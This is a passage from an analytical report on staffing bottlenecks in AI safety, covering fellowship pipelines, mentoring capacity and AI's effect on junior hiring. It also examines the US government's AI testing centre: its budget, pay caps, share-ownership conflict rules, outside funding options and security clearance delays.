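Most fellows seem to stay in the field. MATS reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10 per cent have co-founded an organisation. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found a similar share, 80 per cent, in more than 600 profiles of people from nine programmes, several of them in governance. That result is preliminary, and some of those people were still fellows. More than 10 per cent had gone on to another fellowship, possibly because they could not find a job at the next step. Neither source shows how many alumni became senior.

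### The missing routes into advocacy and operations

Governance researchers can get fellowships, but finding a job afterward is harder. Many jobs are in Washington or Brussels, and some government posts require a degree in law or policy.

AI safety advocacy has had almost no entry-level routes. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress, closed for lack of money. A former employee wrote afterward that most AI safety advocates had more than ten years' experience, and knew of more than ten fellowships for researchers but none that led directly into advocacy.

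A few programmes have since begun to fill this gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* runs part-time from September 2026 to February 2027 and pays a $5,000 stipend. Each fellow tries to get one policy idea adopted by meeting decision-makers and building coalitions. Successif's *AI Policy Strategy Fellowship (2026)* is a free 17-week course for professionals who already work in AI safety or policy and want to turn research into legislation, regulation or advocacy. A beginner who wants to learn lobbying still has few places to apply, since the Successif course is for people already in the field and the Federation's stipend is too small to live on for five months.

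In operations, organisations can usually hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they want programme managers who already understand AI safety. Such people have often come through fellowships, most of which select for research skills. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, based on anecdotes, that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Without a head of operations, an organisation may be unable to take on several researchers it has the money to hire.

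Programmes that offer a first step into work outside traditional research are also starting to appear. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* gives people three months at a leading AI governance research centre to carry out projects other than traditional research, and welcomes applicants from operations, communications, fundraising and issue advocacy. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026.

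Few people then move on to leadership. In most companies, managers earn more and have higher status than the people they manage. But AI safety tends to reward researchers at least as well as leaders, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, so a successful researcher has little reason to take on the risk of running an organisation. Some take over out of duty when a leader leaves. This hides the vacancy, and the new leader may be much better at research than at management.

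### Too few people to supervise juniors

The people MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 thought the main obstacle for technical organisations was a lack of senior people to supervise juniors. Each senior can mentor only a few people well, even when there is money to hire more. Employers therefore look for candidates who need almost no supervision, which usually means people who are already senior. Juniors who need a few years of training don't get it, so few become seniors who could train the next group.

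A simple model shows why more applicants don't solve this. (The figures are invented.) Suppose a field has 100 seniors, each of whom trains three juniors at a time. Training takes five years, and half of the juniors stay in the field when they finish. If their starting dates are evenly spread, 60 of the 300 juniors finish each year and 30 of them become new seniors. In general:

new seniors per year = S × m × r / T

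S is the number of seniors, m is the number of juniors each senior trains, r is the share of juniors who stay, and T is the length of training in years. The formula does not include the number of applicants.

| Change | New seniors per year |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Ten times as many applicants | 30 |
| 80 per cent stay instead of half | 48 |
| Training takes three years instead of five | 50 |
| Each senior trains six juniors | 60 |
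| Each senior trains only one junior | 10 |

More applicants might help indirectly, because employers could choose juniors who learn faster or are more likely to stay. But if employers respond to the shortage by training only one junior per senior, and 10 of the 100 seniors leave each year, the field stops growing.

An employer may have good reason to train fewer juniors than the field needs, because it pays to train people whom another organisation can hire as soon as they finish. Every employer would benefit if all of them trained more people, but each one saves money by leaving the training to the others.

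The model probably overestimates how long training takes in such a young field. Julian Hazell, who wrote the 2023 list of hoped-for talent profiles, went straight from graduate school to grantmaking at Coefficient Giving and now heads AI strategy at another foundation. Three years may be more realistic than five for some jobs, but jobs that require ten years' worth of contacts in Congress take longer to prepare for.

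Mentors may also be easier to find than the interviews suggest. MATS accepted everyone who offered to be a mentor in summer 2022, but only 27 per cent for its winter 2026 programme. It may have turned the others down because they weren't good enough, or because it lacked the money or staff for more fellows. Mentoring a fellow for three months takes much less time than supervising an employee for several years, so these figures mainly weaken the case for a mentor shortage at the fellowship stage. Some large organisations also told MATS that they had enough senior staff to supervise more people, but that internal limits on headcount kept them from hiring.

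### Is AI removing junior jobs?

The people MATS interviewed expected AI to raise the standard for entry. They thought that within two to five years organisations would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work others had designed, and more people who could judge which work was worth doing. An employer that gives routine tasks to AI saves supervision time now, but juniors used to learn by doing those tasks.

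Evidence from the wider labour market partly supports the idea that employers are cutting entry-level jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records to compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. By mid-2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed jobs was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) found that the fall came mainly from fewer people entering these jobs from outside the workforce, and much less from layoffs.

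The clearest evidence linking a fall in junior hiring to a particular tool comes from software. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) estimates that companies hired about 40 per cent fewer junior software engineers each quarter after adopting GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The estimate for experienced engineers was also a fall, of about 15 per cent, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

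Other studies disagree. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that in occupations highly exposed to AI, adverts for junior and senior jobs have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists further studies that found no distinct drop in junior hiring, and one in which accounting for remote work made AI's apparent effect much weaker in some settings. In South Korea, only 4.4 per cent of IT job adverts were for entry-level posts, but *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) warns that it is hard to show that AI caused the decline in junior hiring there.

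AI has probably reduced junior hiring in software, while its effect on other jobs is less certain. None of these studies covered AI governance. A junior policy researcher spends much of the day summarising documents and writing first drafts, which AI can do, so the job may be at risk. A junior lobbyist who spends the day in meetings is probably safer. But AI might also make juniors easier to train, if it can comment on drafts that a senior would otherwise have to review. In the model above, if this let each senior train four juniors instead of three, the field would gain 40 new seniors a year instead of 30.

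### Are employers turning away people who could do the work?

Some experienced professionals who have tried to enter AI safety think employers are creating much of the shortage themselves. In 2026, interviewers spoke to 18 people who were making this move from fields such as law, government and technology, and who had an average of 15 years' experience. One of them went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Posts in the field stay open for months, even though one organisation had received 670 applications for a single post and a hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to go further.

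Several people told a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, that former government employees are too rigid for AI work. Yet MATS's interviewees said governance candidates lacked direct experience of government.

Employers rely heavily on referrals. Those MATS interviewed gave the most weight to having worked with the candidate, followed by an endorsement from a colleague they trusted. One complained that "every professor says their students are brilliant". This favours people who already know somebody in the field. A senior civil servant may have excellent references from people no AI safety organisation has heard of.

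It is not clear how well these signals predict performance. MATS (2026) compared its fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors gave them later. Information from the applications explained 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. A reference from an AI safety organisation strongly predicted admission but only modestly predicted ratings. A standard coding test also predicted admission, but had almost no relationship with ratings.

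These results need care because MATS could only rate people it had admitted. If a good reference helps weak applicants get in, or if everyone admitted has good references, references will look less useful among fellows than they were among applicants. Similarly, height would look less useful for predicting points among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall. Still, an employer who rejects somebody for lacking the right reference should not be very confident in the decision.

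Employers have reasons to be careful about hiring. Some candidates with impressive operations experience did badly in work trials. Others could not discuss the experience on their CVs, which AI had apparently tailored to the advert. Bad hires can also do lasting damage to a small group. Several people told the former Center for AI Policy employee that hiring too quickly had probably been the group's most significant mistake, because it left staff in roles that didn't suit them.

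But work also goes undone while a post is empty. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employer can hire somebody now with a 70 per cent chance of doing the job well, or search for another eight months and find somebody with a 90 per cent chance. Over two years, hiring now produces 16.8 months of good work on average, and waiting produces 14.4. Waiting is better only if a bad hire does enough harm to cancel more than 12 months of a good employee's work. A lobbyist who alienates an important legislator might do that much harm, but a bad events manager probably would not.

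Much depends on how long it takes an outsider to learn enough about AI safety. Some employers think a competent professional can do so in weeks. One organisation hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to work with outside institutions, and reported that this person learned quickly and greatly improved its work. A sceptic who has run an AI safety group replied that learning that quickly would take a lot of individual mentoring, and that people who say otherwise have low standards. Both may be right about different jobs, since somebody choosing a research agenda needs a much deeper understanding of competing views about AI risk than somebody running payroll.

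Some organisations welcome experienced outsiders. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a senior fellow with more than 20 years in national security and technology policy, who once led teams that set personnel policy for 1.4 million American soldiers and civilians.

The two explanations probably reinforce each other. Organisations with too few supervisors are afraid of hiring anyone who might need supervision, so they rely on people they know. This excludes some of the experienced managers who could have supervised the juniors. The interviews with outsiders can't show how often this exclusion happens, because many participants had responded to an article about hiring problems, and most people who are rejected for a job think they could have done it. The case against employers is strongest in operations and government relations, where many of the skills are learned outside AI safety.

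### What money can buy

Funding more research fellowships is easy, but it adds people at the stage that already has the most. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, as well as housing, meals and travel. It put 63 good candidates on a waiting list. Stipends and computing for all of them would have cost $1.7 million, a small sum compared with the field's income, but the candidates would also have needed mentors and, later, jobs.

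Money could do more at the next step. A funder can pay organisations for the hours seniors spend training juniors, so an employer loses less if the junior later leaves. It can also pay for research managers, who help researchers plan and finish their work. A research manager doesn't need to be an excellent researcher, so more people could do the job. If research managers took over half the supervision in the model, each senior could train six juniors and the field would gain 60 new seniors a year, though the first extra seniors would appear only after five years.

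Longer posts would give employers more time to judge candidates. MATS's interviewees found three months too short to tell who could work independently. Horizon, a Washington non-profit, places technology specialists in full-time policy posts for one to two years and pays junior fellows $78,000 a year plus $17,000 in place of benefits (Horizon, 2026). It reports that more than 90 per cent of its fellowship alumni have moved into full-time roles, but it chooses strong candidates, so many might have found such jobs anyway.

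Training a junior to senior level is expensive. At Horizon's junior rate, five years of pay and benefits come to $475,000. If half of the juniors stay, each new senior costs $950,000, not counting the supervisor's time. Part of that money pays for useful work the juniors do during those years. Some organisations suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a full fellowship does, though less research would get done.

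Helping experienced people change careers can be much cheaper than training juniors. Horizon runs a nine-month, part-time Career Accelerator that offers mentoring, introductions to hiring managers and grants of up to $100,000. The grants can support mid-career professionals for three to 12 months between jobs or fund them in an unpaid policy role. Even if every recipient got the full amount, this would cost less per new senior staff member than training juniors, as long as at least one recipient in nine reached a senior post.

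Demand for the programme has been high. Horizon expected about 150 applications for the first cohort and planned to take 15 people, but it received almost 350 and took 28, according to *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* (2026), its advert for someone to run the programme. The second cohort had about 45 participants, and Horizon still deferred strong candidates because it lacked capacity. By January 2026 it had committed about $400,000 in grants, an average of less than $7,000 per participant, and more than 15 people in the first cohort had received a grant.

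The advert does not give the number of participants who found AI policy jobs, so it is too early to know how well the grants work. But another grant could make a difference in this part of the field within a year. Horizon wants to admit 100 to 150 people annually and has found more good applicants than it can take. It needs staff to run the programme and money for the grants. Some participants already have professional experience that would take a junior employee years to gain.

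## What keeps governments from hiring the experts they want?

Government offices have less freedom than charities to set salaries and hire quickly, because legislators decide their budgets and general rules govern hiring and pay. The best documented case is the US Commerce Department's AI centre, which tests new models when the companies agree. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in June 2025, then CAISSI (Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) in autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

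In February 2026 the centre was recruiting security researchers under a special authority for jobs with a "severe shortage of candidates". By 30 September it had stopped recruiting. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes the work of six teams and states that none of them is hiring.

### A budget for about 30 people

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, puts the British budget at almost six times CAISSI's in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The two ratios are roughly consistent, because Transformer puts CAISSI's budget at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that CAISSI is spending over two years.

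Staff numbers can be roughly estimated from the cost per employee. The Washington think tank IFP assumes an average salary of $195,200, or about $350,000 with benefits and other operating costs. It adds 10 per cent for overheads, then 18 per cent of that total for contracts, grants and computing, which brings the cost to about $454,000 per employee a year.

| Annual budget | Source of the figure | Staff it would pay for |
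|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's allocation for 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The allocation plus half of the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | A bill before the House of Representatives | 44 |
| $28 million | NIST's request for 2027 | 62 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate of what CAISSI needs | 185 |
| $100 million | The estimate of the bill's sponsor | 220 |

The true numbers could be somewhat higher, because IFP applies the same salary to administrators as to engineers. But a staff of about 30 is consistent with Transformer's report that the British institute has more than three times as many people. It has over 100 technical staff, according to AI Directory's *UK AI Security Institute model for government AI testing*.

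A few departures badly hurt an office this small. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. If the centre has 30 staff, those three are a tenth of its workforce. It also had no permanent director by then, after the White House removed one within days and the next resigned.

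Politicians of both parties want CAISI to have more money. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre had received $10 million in each of the last three financial years, and that the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, agreed at a hearing in July 2026 that it could use more. A bill sponsored by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte would set funding at $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the centre needs nearly $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment to that effect. According to Transformer, a House rule stopped the committee from exceeding $20 million. Even if the bill passes, Congress will have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

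NIST could increase CAISI's budget without waiting for Congress. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the legislators' instruction to NIST, which gives CAISI "up to $10,000,000" out of at least $55 million for AI work. Agencies normally follow such instructions because the same committees write the next budget. But IFP estimates that NIST's leaders control how to spend about 70 per cent of the $1.1 billion account that funds its laboratories. One per cent of that share would be nearly $8 million, enough to increase CAISI's budget by half.

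The laboratories would resist, since they may soon have less to spend. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027, while total funding for laboratory programmes would fall from about $844 million to $729 million.

The hiring stop may have causes other than the size of the budget. The careers page was last updated on the last day of the US fiscal year, when managers often don't know how much they will be able to spend next. An office without a permanent director may also put off hiring. Even so, a bigger budget from Congress is the only thing that would clearly let CAISI open more posts, and a private donor can't simply provide the money instead.

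IFP's estimate of $84 million, which starts from a list of CAISI's tasks, is a better guide to what the United States should spend on AI testing than its comparison with Britain. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of government spending to AI testing as Britain does, but testing a model costs about the same however large the government is.

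### Which limits are set by law?

Several kinds of rule limit what CAISSI can do, and most have exceptions.

| Limit | Who sets it | Lawful way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Congress | NIST can move some money from other work |
| Number of staff | Mostly the budget and senior officials, since no statute establishes CAISSI or fixes its size | A larger budget |
| Ranking of applicants | Federal hiring law | Direct-hire authority |
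| Ordinary pay ceiling | Federal pay law | Bonuses and a few special categories of post |
| Work that affects an official's own shares | Criminal law | Selling the shares, standing aside or getting a waiver |
| Outside payment of an official's salary | Criminal law | Exceptions such as temporary assignments |

Hiring procedure is the barrier people complain about most, but the government has already removed much of it for AI jobs. In a normal federal competition, officials must rate and rank applicants and give preference to military veterans. Under direct-hire authority, they can skip these steps and send the hiring manager every applicant who meets the minimum requirements. NIST used this authority for the security research jobs.

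The term "severe shortage" in that advert is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agency can use it without having counted its own applicants. A severe shortage is one of the legal grounds for direct hiring, and the government's personnel office has approved direct hiring for technical AI roles across government until 2028. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, concludes that attracting suitable candidates is now harder than choosing between them.

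Some awkward rules still apply under direct hiring. CVs can't exceed two pages, and officials ignore anything after that. An academic used to sending a ten-page list of publications might leave out the experience the job requires. Applicants also have to give the month, year and weekly hours of relevant work. Paid or unpaid work of the right kind qualifies someone for the security research jobs, but a doctorate alone does not.

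Agencies can also publicize jobs poorly, a problem that would cost almost nothing to fix. One research post was open from 4 to 29 December 2025, but the announcement on CAISI's website, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, is dated 19 December. Anyone who relied on the website had ten days, including Christmas, to apply.

New staff also have less job security than many people expect from a government job. An appointment to the security team can last up to four years without the employee having to compete for it again, but it may begin with a one-year trial. The employee then loses the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them serves the public interest. The trial period matters more after 2025, when most of the institute's staff were still on probation and the administration planned mass firings of probationary employees, according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government*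 (2025).

Candidates may face a long wait for vetting even after a job offer. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a clearance backlog at the federal cybersecurity agency.

### How far does pay fall short?

CAISI's December 2025 advert offered a salary between $120,579 and $195,200. *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026), NIST's February advert, offered slightly more, between $121,785 and $197,200. NIST has its own pay system, designed to reward performance, but the top of the December range equaled the 2025 pay ceiling for most federal employees.

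AI companies pay far more than governments do. The America First Policy Institute puts the median pay of software engineers in the industry above $500,000, based on what employees report to a pay-tracking website. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the federal pay ceiling, and senior researchers at least five times as much as the ceiling. Those multiples come to about $390,000 and $976,000.

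Both organisations are arguing for new ways to hire, so they have a reason to stress the gap. Much company pay also comes as shares, which may lose value. But even if the true median were only $350,000, an engineer earning that much would lose more than $150,000 a year by joining CAISSI at the top of its pay range.

An agency can narrow the gap a little with annual bonuses of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with the personnel office's approval. A tester on $195,200 could receive a total of $244,000 with a 25 per cent bonus. A 50 per cent bonus would raise the total to $292,800, but a separate limit on combined pay and bonuses would have cut this to $250,600 in 2025. For exceptional posts, the personnel office can approve "critical position pay" above that limit. IFP suggests using special categories for senior scientists, and the Pentagon can pay a limited number of experts outside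 the normal scale.

CAISI could not afford to match industry pay even if there were no pay caps. If it had 33 engineers earning $195,200 each, raising their salaries to $500,000 would cost about $10 million a year, as much as its whole allocation from Congress. The centre could instead hire 22 more people at current rates, if enough good candidates would accept.

Some experts are willing to work for government. Transformer describes CAISSI's staff as among the strongest technical talent in Washington. In July 2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning models at OpenAI. The US Tech Force, a federal programme that hires technologists for one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month for about 1,000 places. Filling in a form takes little commitment, and most of those people are probably not qualified to test a frontier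 model, but CAISSI would need only about one in 1,600 of them to fill 22 posts.

Kratsios told the hearing that the government should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". A short stay makes low pay easier to accept. An engineer who moves from $500,000 to $195,200 for two years gives up about $610,000, while one who stays for ten gives up more than $3 million. But when a tester leaves after two years, the office loses knowledge that the replacement then has to acquire. Tech Force also leaves the host agency to pay the salary, so it doesn't help an office that has already spent its budget.

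### Did Britain fill its posts by paying more?

Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same work as CAISI and has hired many more people. It pays well by British civil service standards. *Misuse Red Team*, its September 2026 advert for people who attack models' safeguards to find weaknesses, offered £65,000 to £145,000. The £145,000 at the top level consists of £74,605 in basic salary and a £70,395 technical allowance. The institute can pay this allowance because the job is outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data staff.

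But the institute does not pay more than CAISI. At $1.30 to the pound, its highest salary is about $188,500, slightly less than the top of CAISI's range, so higher pay can't explain why the British institute is three times the size. AI salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco, so its staff may give up less pay by leaving industry. Google DeepMind and other AI companies compete for the same people in London, though, and the institute has still recruited from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

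The AI Security Institute's larger budget probably matters most because it pays for more posts. The institute can also recruit from a wider pool. Its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* states that it can hire people of almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while CAISSI hires only American citizens. The institute's staff can work partly from home or from offices in several other cities, but CAISSI expects most staff to come to an office in Washington or San Francisco.

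Influence also attracts experts to government. A researcher who gives up hundreds of thousands of dollars to join probably wants to see the work used. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and companies credit the institute in their published safety documents with finding specific vulnerabilities. CAISSI also tests models, but in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

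The institute in London has money but still has some staffing problems. Its careers page quotes praise from its former chief scientist and former research director, so at least two of its most senior scientists have left those posts. In September 2026 it was still recruiting at four levels of seniority, but a growing organisation always has vacancies, so this is weak evidence of a shortage.

The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, took a more conventional approach. When the office opened in 2024, the European Commission planned to give it a staff of about 140. The office recruited technology specialists largely as contract agents, who work for a fixed term on the Commission's standard pay grades and normally have to be EU citizens. Because the target of 140 also covers lawyers, economists and administrators, meeting it would not prove that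 standard pay attracts enough people who can evaluate a frontier model.

### What happens to company shares?

Section 208 of the federal criminal code limits the work that an engineer who still owns shares in an AI company can do for the US government. It forbids officials to take a substantial personal part in a particular matter, such as the test of one company's model, if they know the outcome would affect their financial interests. The interests of a spouse or a child under 18 also count, as do those of any organisation where the official still works or is negotiating for a job.

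New CAISSI staff on the security team must file a confidential financial report within 30 days of starting and every year after that. A staff member who owned $2 million of OpenAI shares couldn't test an OpenAI model, because a bad result could reduce the value of the shares. They may also have to avoid working on general standards for frontier models, which would affect OpenAI along with its competitors. Testing a rival's model could create the same problem if the result would directly affect OpenAI's business.

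Standing aside works well when conflicts are rare. An official at an environmental agency who owns shares in one chemical company can leave that company's cases to a colleague. But only a few companies develop frontier models, so a CAISI tester who avoided everything that affects one of them might have little left to do. Regulations have long let officials work on a case while holding up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in a company involved, but this exemption doesn't cover shares in private companies. An agency can also grant a waiver if it decides that an interest is too small to influence the official's work, though that would be hard to justify for an interest of $2 million.

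Selling the investments removes the conflict, and tax law lets officials defer the tax on their gains. An official who must sell can ask the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture before selling. If the official then puts the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days of the sale, they owe no capital gains tax until they sell those new investments.

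Suppose the $2 million of shares originally cost $200,000. At a federal rate of 23.8 per cent, the tax on the $1.8 million gain would be $428,400. The certificate postpones this tax and keeps the whole $2 million invested, but it does not compensate the official for growth in the shares after the sale. If OpenAI's value doubled during the official's two years in government, selling would have cost them $2 million, more than three times the salary they gave up in the earlier example. An employee who expects AI companies to grow very quickly, as many people worried about AI do, will see this as a large cost.

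Unvested shares, which a company has promised to hand over if the employee stays for a certain time, are harder to deal with. The employee usually can't sell them and loses them on leaving. If the company lets the employee keep them during government service, they remain a financial interest, and the same restrictions apply. The certificate does not help with shares that can't be sold yet, or with the income tax due when shares vest.

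A company could hand over the shares early, before the employee starts the government job. This is simplest under an existing policy that applies to everyone who leaves. If the company makes a special decision because the employee is entering government, and the payment is worth more than $10,000, ethics rules generally bar the new official from cases involving that company for two years, which would be the entire length of a two-year tour of duty.

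These rules have a good purpose, because the public could not trust a safety test run by someone who would lose $1 million if the model failed. How many people the rules keep away is less clear. The America First Policy Institute reports that AI experts are often reluctant to sell their shares, and the Federation of American Scientists lists company shares as a complication in hiring, but neither gives a count. The rules probably affect senior employees who joined a company early the most, and academics and new graduates only slightly.

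### How can outside money help?

Donors cannot top up the salaries of most employees of the executive branch, which includes CAISSI, because Section 209 of the criminal code bars anyone outside the government from paying them for their official work. If a charity gave a CAISSI tester an extra $150,000 a year for staying in the job, both would be breaking the law. Experts cannot work for free either, because the Antideficiency Act bars agencies from accepting voluntary services unless there is an emergency or a specific law allows it.

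Congress has more freedom because section 209 does not apply to its staff and its ethics rules allow offices to host fellows paid by outside organisations. TechCongress has placed technologists with members and committees this way since 2016. Horizon places fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The practice has attracted some controversy over donors' influence.

Most Horizon alumni go on to full-time roles, but not necessarily in government. These programmes have a clear advantage for donors, because each additional fellow adds a person to a public office without the office having to pay a salary. A fellow in a senator's office can explain a test result to the people writing a law, but can't replace a tester at CAISI, who needs access to the models.

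The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a federal agency borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some non-profits for up to two years, extendable to four. Borrowed staff can remain employees of their home organisation, which may keep paying all or part of their salary. A professor who earns $250,000 can therefore work at CAISSI without a pay cut, even though CAISSI could not offer that salary.

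Ten such people would increase CAISSI's staff by about a third. If they earned $250,000 each and their home organisations paid them in full, CAISSI would save $2.5 million a year in salaries. But the law is meant for lending existing staff. A person must normally have worked for the home organisation for at least 90 days, so a donor can't fund a new position at a non-profit and send the new hire to CAISSI immediately. Private companies can't take part, which excludes most frontier engineers. Borrowed staff must also obey the conflict-of-interest rules, which treat their home organisation's financial interests as their own. IFP considers these assignments a stopgap that couldn't staff even a minimal version of CAISSI.

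Other arrangements let experts contribute without joining the staff. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits. The America First Policy Institute proposes a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. Such temporary officials are exempt from the ban on outside salaries but not from section 208. A reservist who still worked for Anthropic could help an agency install software but could not test Anthropic's models.

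A proposed law, the EPIC Act, would create a NIST Foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support the agency. The foundation could pay for large fellowship programmes and joint projects with industry, but CAISI would still depend on Congress for its core work. The foundation would have to stay independent of companies whose models CAISI tests, or people would doubt the test results.

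The most ambitious proposal, from the Federation of American Scientists, is for the Commerce Department to set up a National AI Laboratory as a federally funded research and development centre. A university, company or non-profit employs the staff of such a centre under a long-term government contract. Because the staff are not federal employees, the federal pay scale, federal hiring procedures and sections 208 and 209 don't apply to them. The sponsoring department must still ensure that the centre is free of conflicts of interest.

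NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs, is the best-known example. RAND runs several of these centres. The top salary in its AI security advert is $261,400, about a third more than the top of CAISSI's range. Companies still pay far more, but the Federation of American Scientists argues that many industry researchers would accept less for the freedom to choose important problems and publish their work. It points out that some already leave for universities at much lower salaries.

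A laboratory like this would mostly spend public money. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that a small version with a few dozen researchers would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, several times what Congress now gives CAISI. It would also take time to set up. The Commerce Department first gave public notice of its existing centre, which works on cybersecurity, in April 2013 and signed the contract 17 months later, in September 2014. If it gave notice of an AI laboratory in January 2027 and moved equally fast, it would sign the contract in about June 2028, and the operator would then have to start hiring.

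## Whom do clearance, citizenship and language requirements exclude?

Even a laboratory outside the federal pay scale would need the government's approval before putting a new hire on classified work. In the United States that approval is a security clearance, which normally only citizens can get. The three levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Some intelligence material, called sensitive compartmented information, requires a further approval. Even with a clearance, people may see only the classified information they need for their work.

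### Why nobody can apply alone

The process has five stages:

1. **Sponsorship.** An employer decides that a job requires access to classified information and nominates the person who will do it.
2. **Application.** The candidate gives fingerprints and fills in a long form, which asks for ten years of jobs without gaps and for details of relatives.
3. **Investigation.** Investigators check criminal, credit and other records and interview people. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does about 95 per cent of this work for the government.
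4. **Adjudication.** A trained specialist weighs the findings against national guidelines and grants or refuses the clearance.
5. **Continuous vetting.** Automated checks of records continue for as long as the person holds the clearance, and staff review any alerts.

Somebody who wants to test AI models for an intelligence agency can't get a clearance before finding a job, because only an employer can start the process, according to DCSA's *FAQs* for company security officers. A federal agency can sponsor its own recruits, and a company or non-profit can sponsor its employees if it has a contract that requires classified work. The company or non-profit can start the process before the person's first day, but only once the candidate has accepted a written job offer in writing. The job must then start within 30 days of approval according to DCSA, or 45 according to *How to Sponsor an Employee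 for a Clearance*, a recruitment site's guide.

Offering to pay for the investigation doesn't help, because the government conducts and funds it, according to National Security Law Firm's *How Sponsorship Actually Works Inside the Federal System*. Tying each clearance to a job limits how many people can see secrets. DCSA also tells security officers to keep reviewing the number of clearances in their company and reduce it where they can.

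A new audit group founded with charitable money can't sponsor its staff for clearances until it has its own, called a facility clearance. It can't request one itself, so it needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it. According to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, DCSA publishes no processing time for these requests, but it had only 247 pending in the 2025 financial year. With so few pending, finding a sponsor is probably harder than getting through the paperwork.

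A candidate who is refused clearance can appeal. If the appeal fails, the employer must wait a year before asking the government to reconsider, and the candidate can't make that request alone, according to DCSA's *FAQS* on adjudication.

### How long does vetting take?

ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, gives the latest averages for contractors getting their first clearance:

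| Stage | Top Secret (days) | Secret (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Adjudication | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

An employer waits about eight months for a Top Secret clearance and six and a half for a Secret one. At both levels, the decision takes longer than the investigation.

Averages for the whole government look better. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, a group of officials in charge of vetting reform, gives an average of 60 days for investigations in the category that includes Top Secret in the third quarter of the 2026 financial year, compared with 97 for contractors. William Henderson, a retired clearance investigator, explains on ClearanceJobs that the council's averages mix contractors with civil servants and a very large number of military recruits. An 18-year-old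 recruit usually has fewer jobs, addresses and foreign contacts to check than a mid-career engineer.

The council's figure also leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. In an invented example, 90 of 100 cases take 150 days each and the other ten take 600, so the average is 150 days for the fastest 90 per cent but 195 for all 100. Henderson notes that cases involving foreign ties, money problems, crime or drugs can take much longer than average. AI experts who grew up abroad, or who have worked closely with foreign colleagues, are therefore more likely than most applicants to be left out of the official average.

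DCSA now counts every case when it reports contractor times, so the 243-day figure can't be compared directly with older ones. The council plans to make the same change later in 2026, which will raise its averages even if vetting gets no slower.

Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has criticised clearance delays for years. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that in early 2025 agencies took an average of 206 days to complete the fastest 90 per cent of first Top Secret clearances, against a goal of 114 days. Average times had grown since 2022, and agencies had missed their targets for nearly every stage of the process.

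The council's newer figures suggest that waits have become shorter, since the average Top Secret investigation had earlier taken as long as 157 days. But the number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the financial year, which may lengthen waits again. The underlying records are also poor, as GAO found that more than 60 per cent of the 2024 timing data it reviewed were inaccurate or incomplete.

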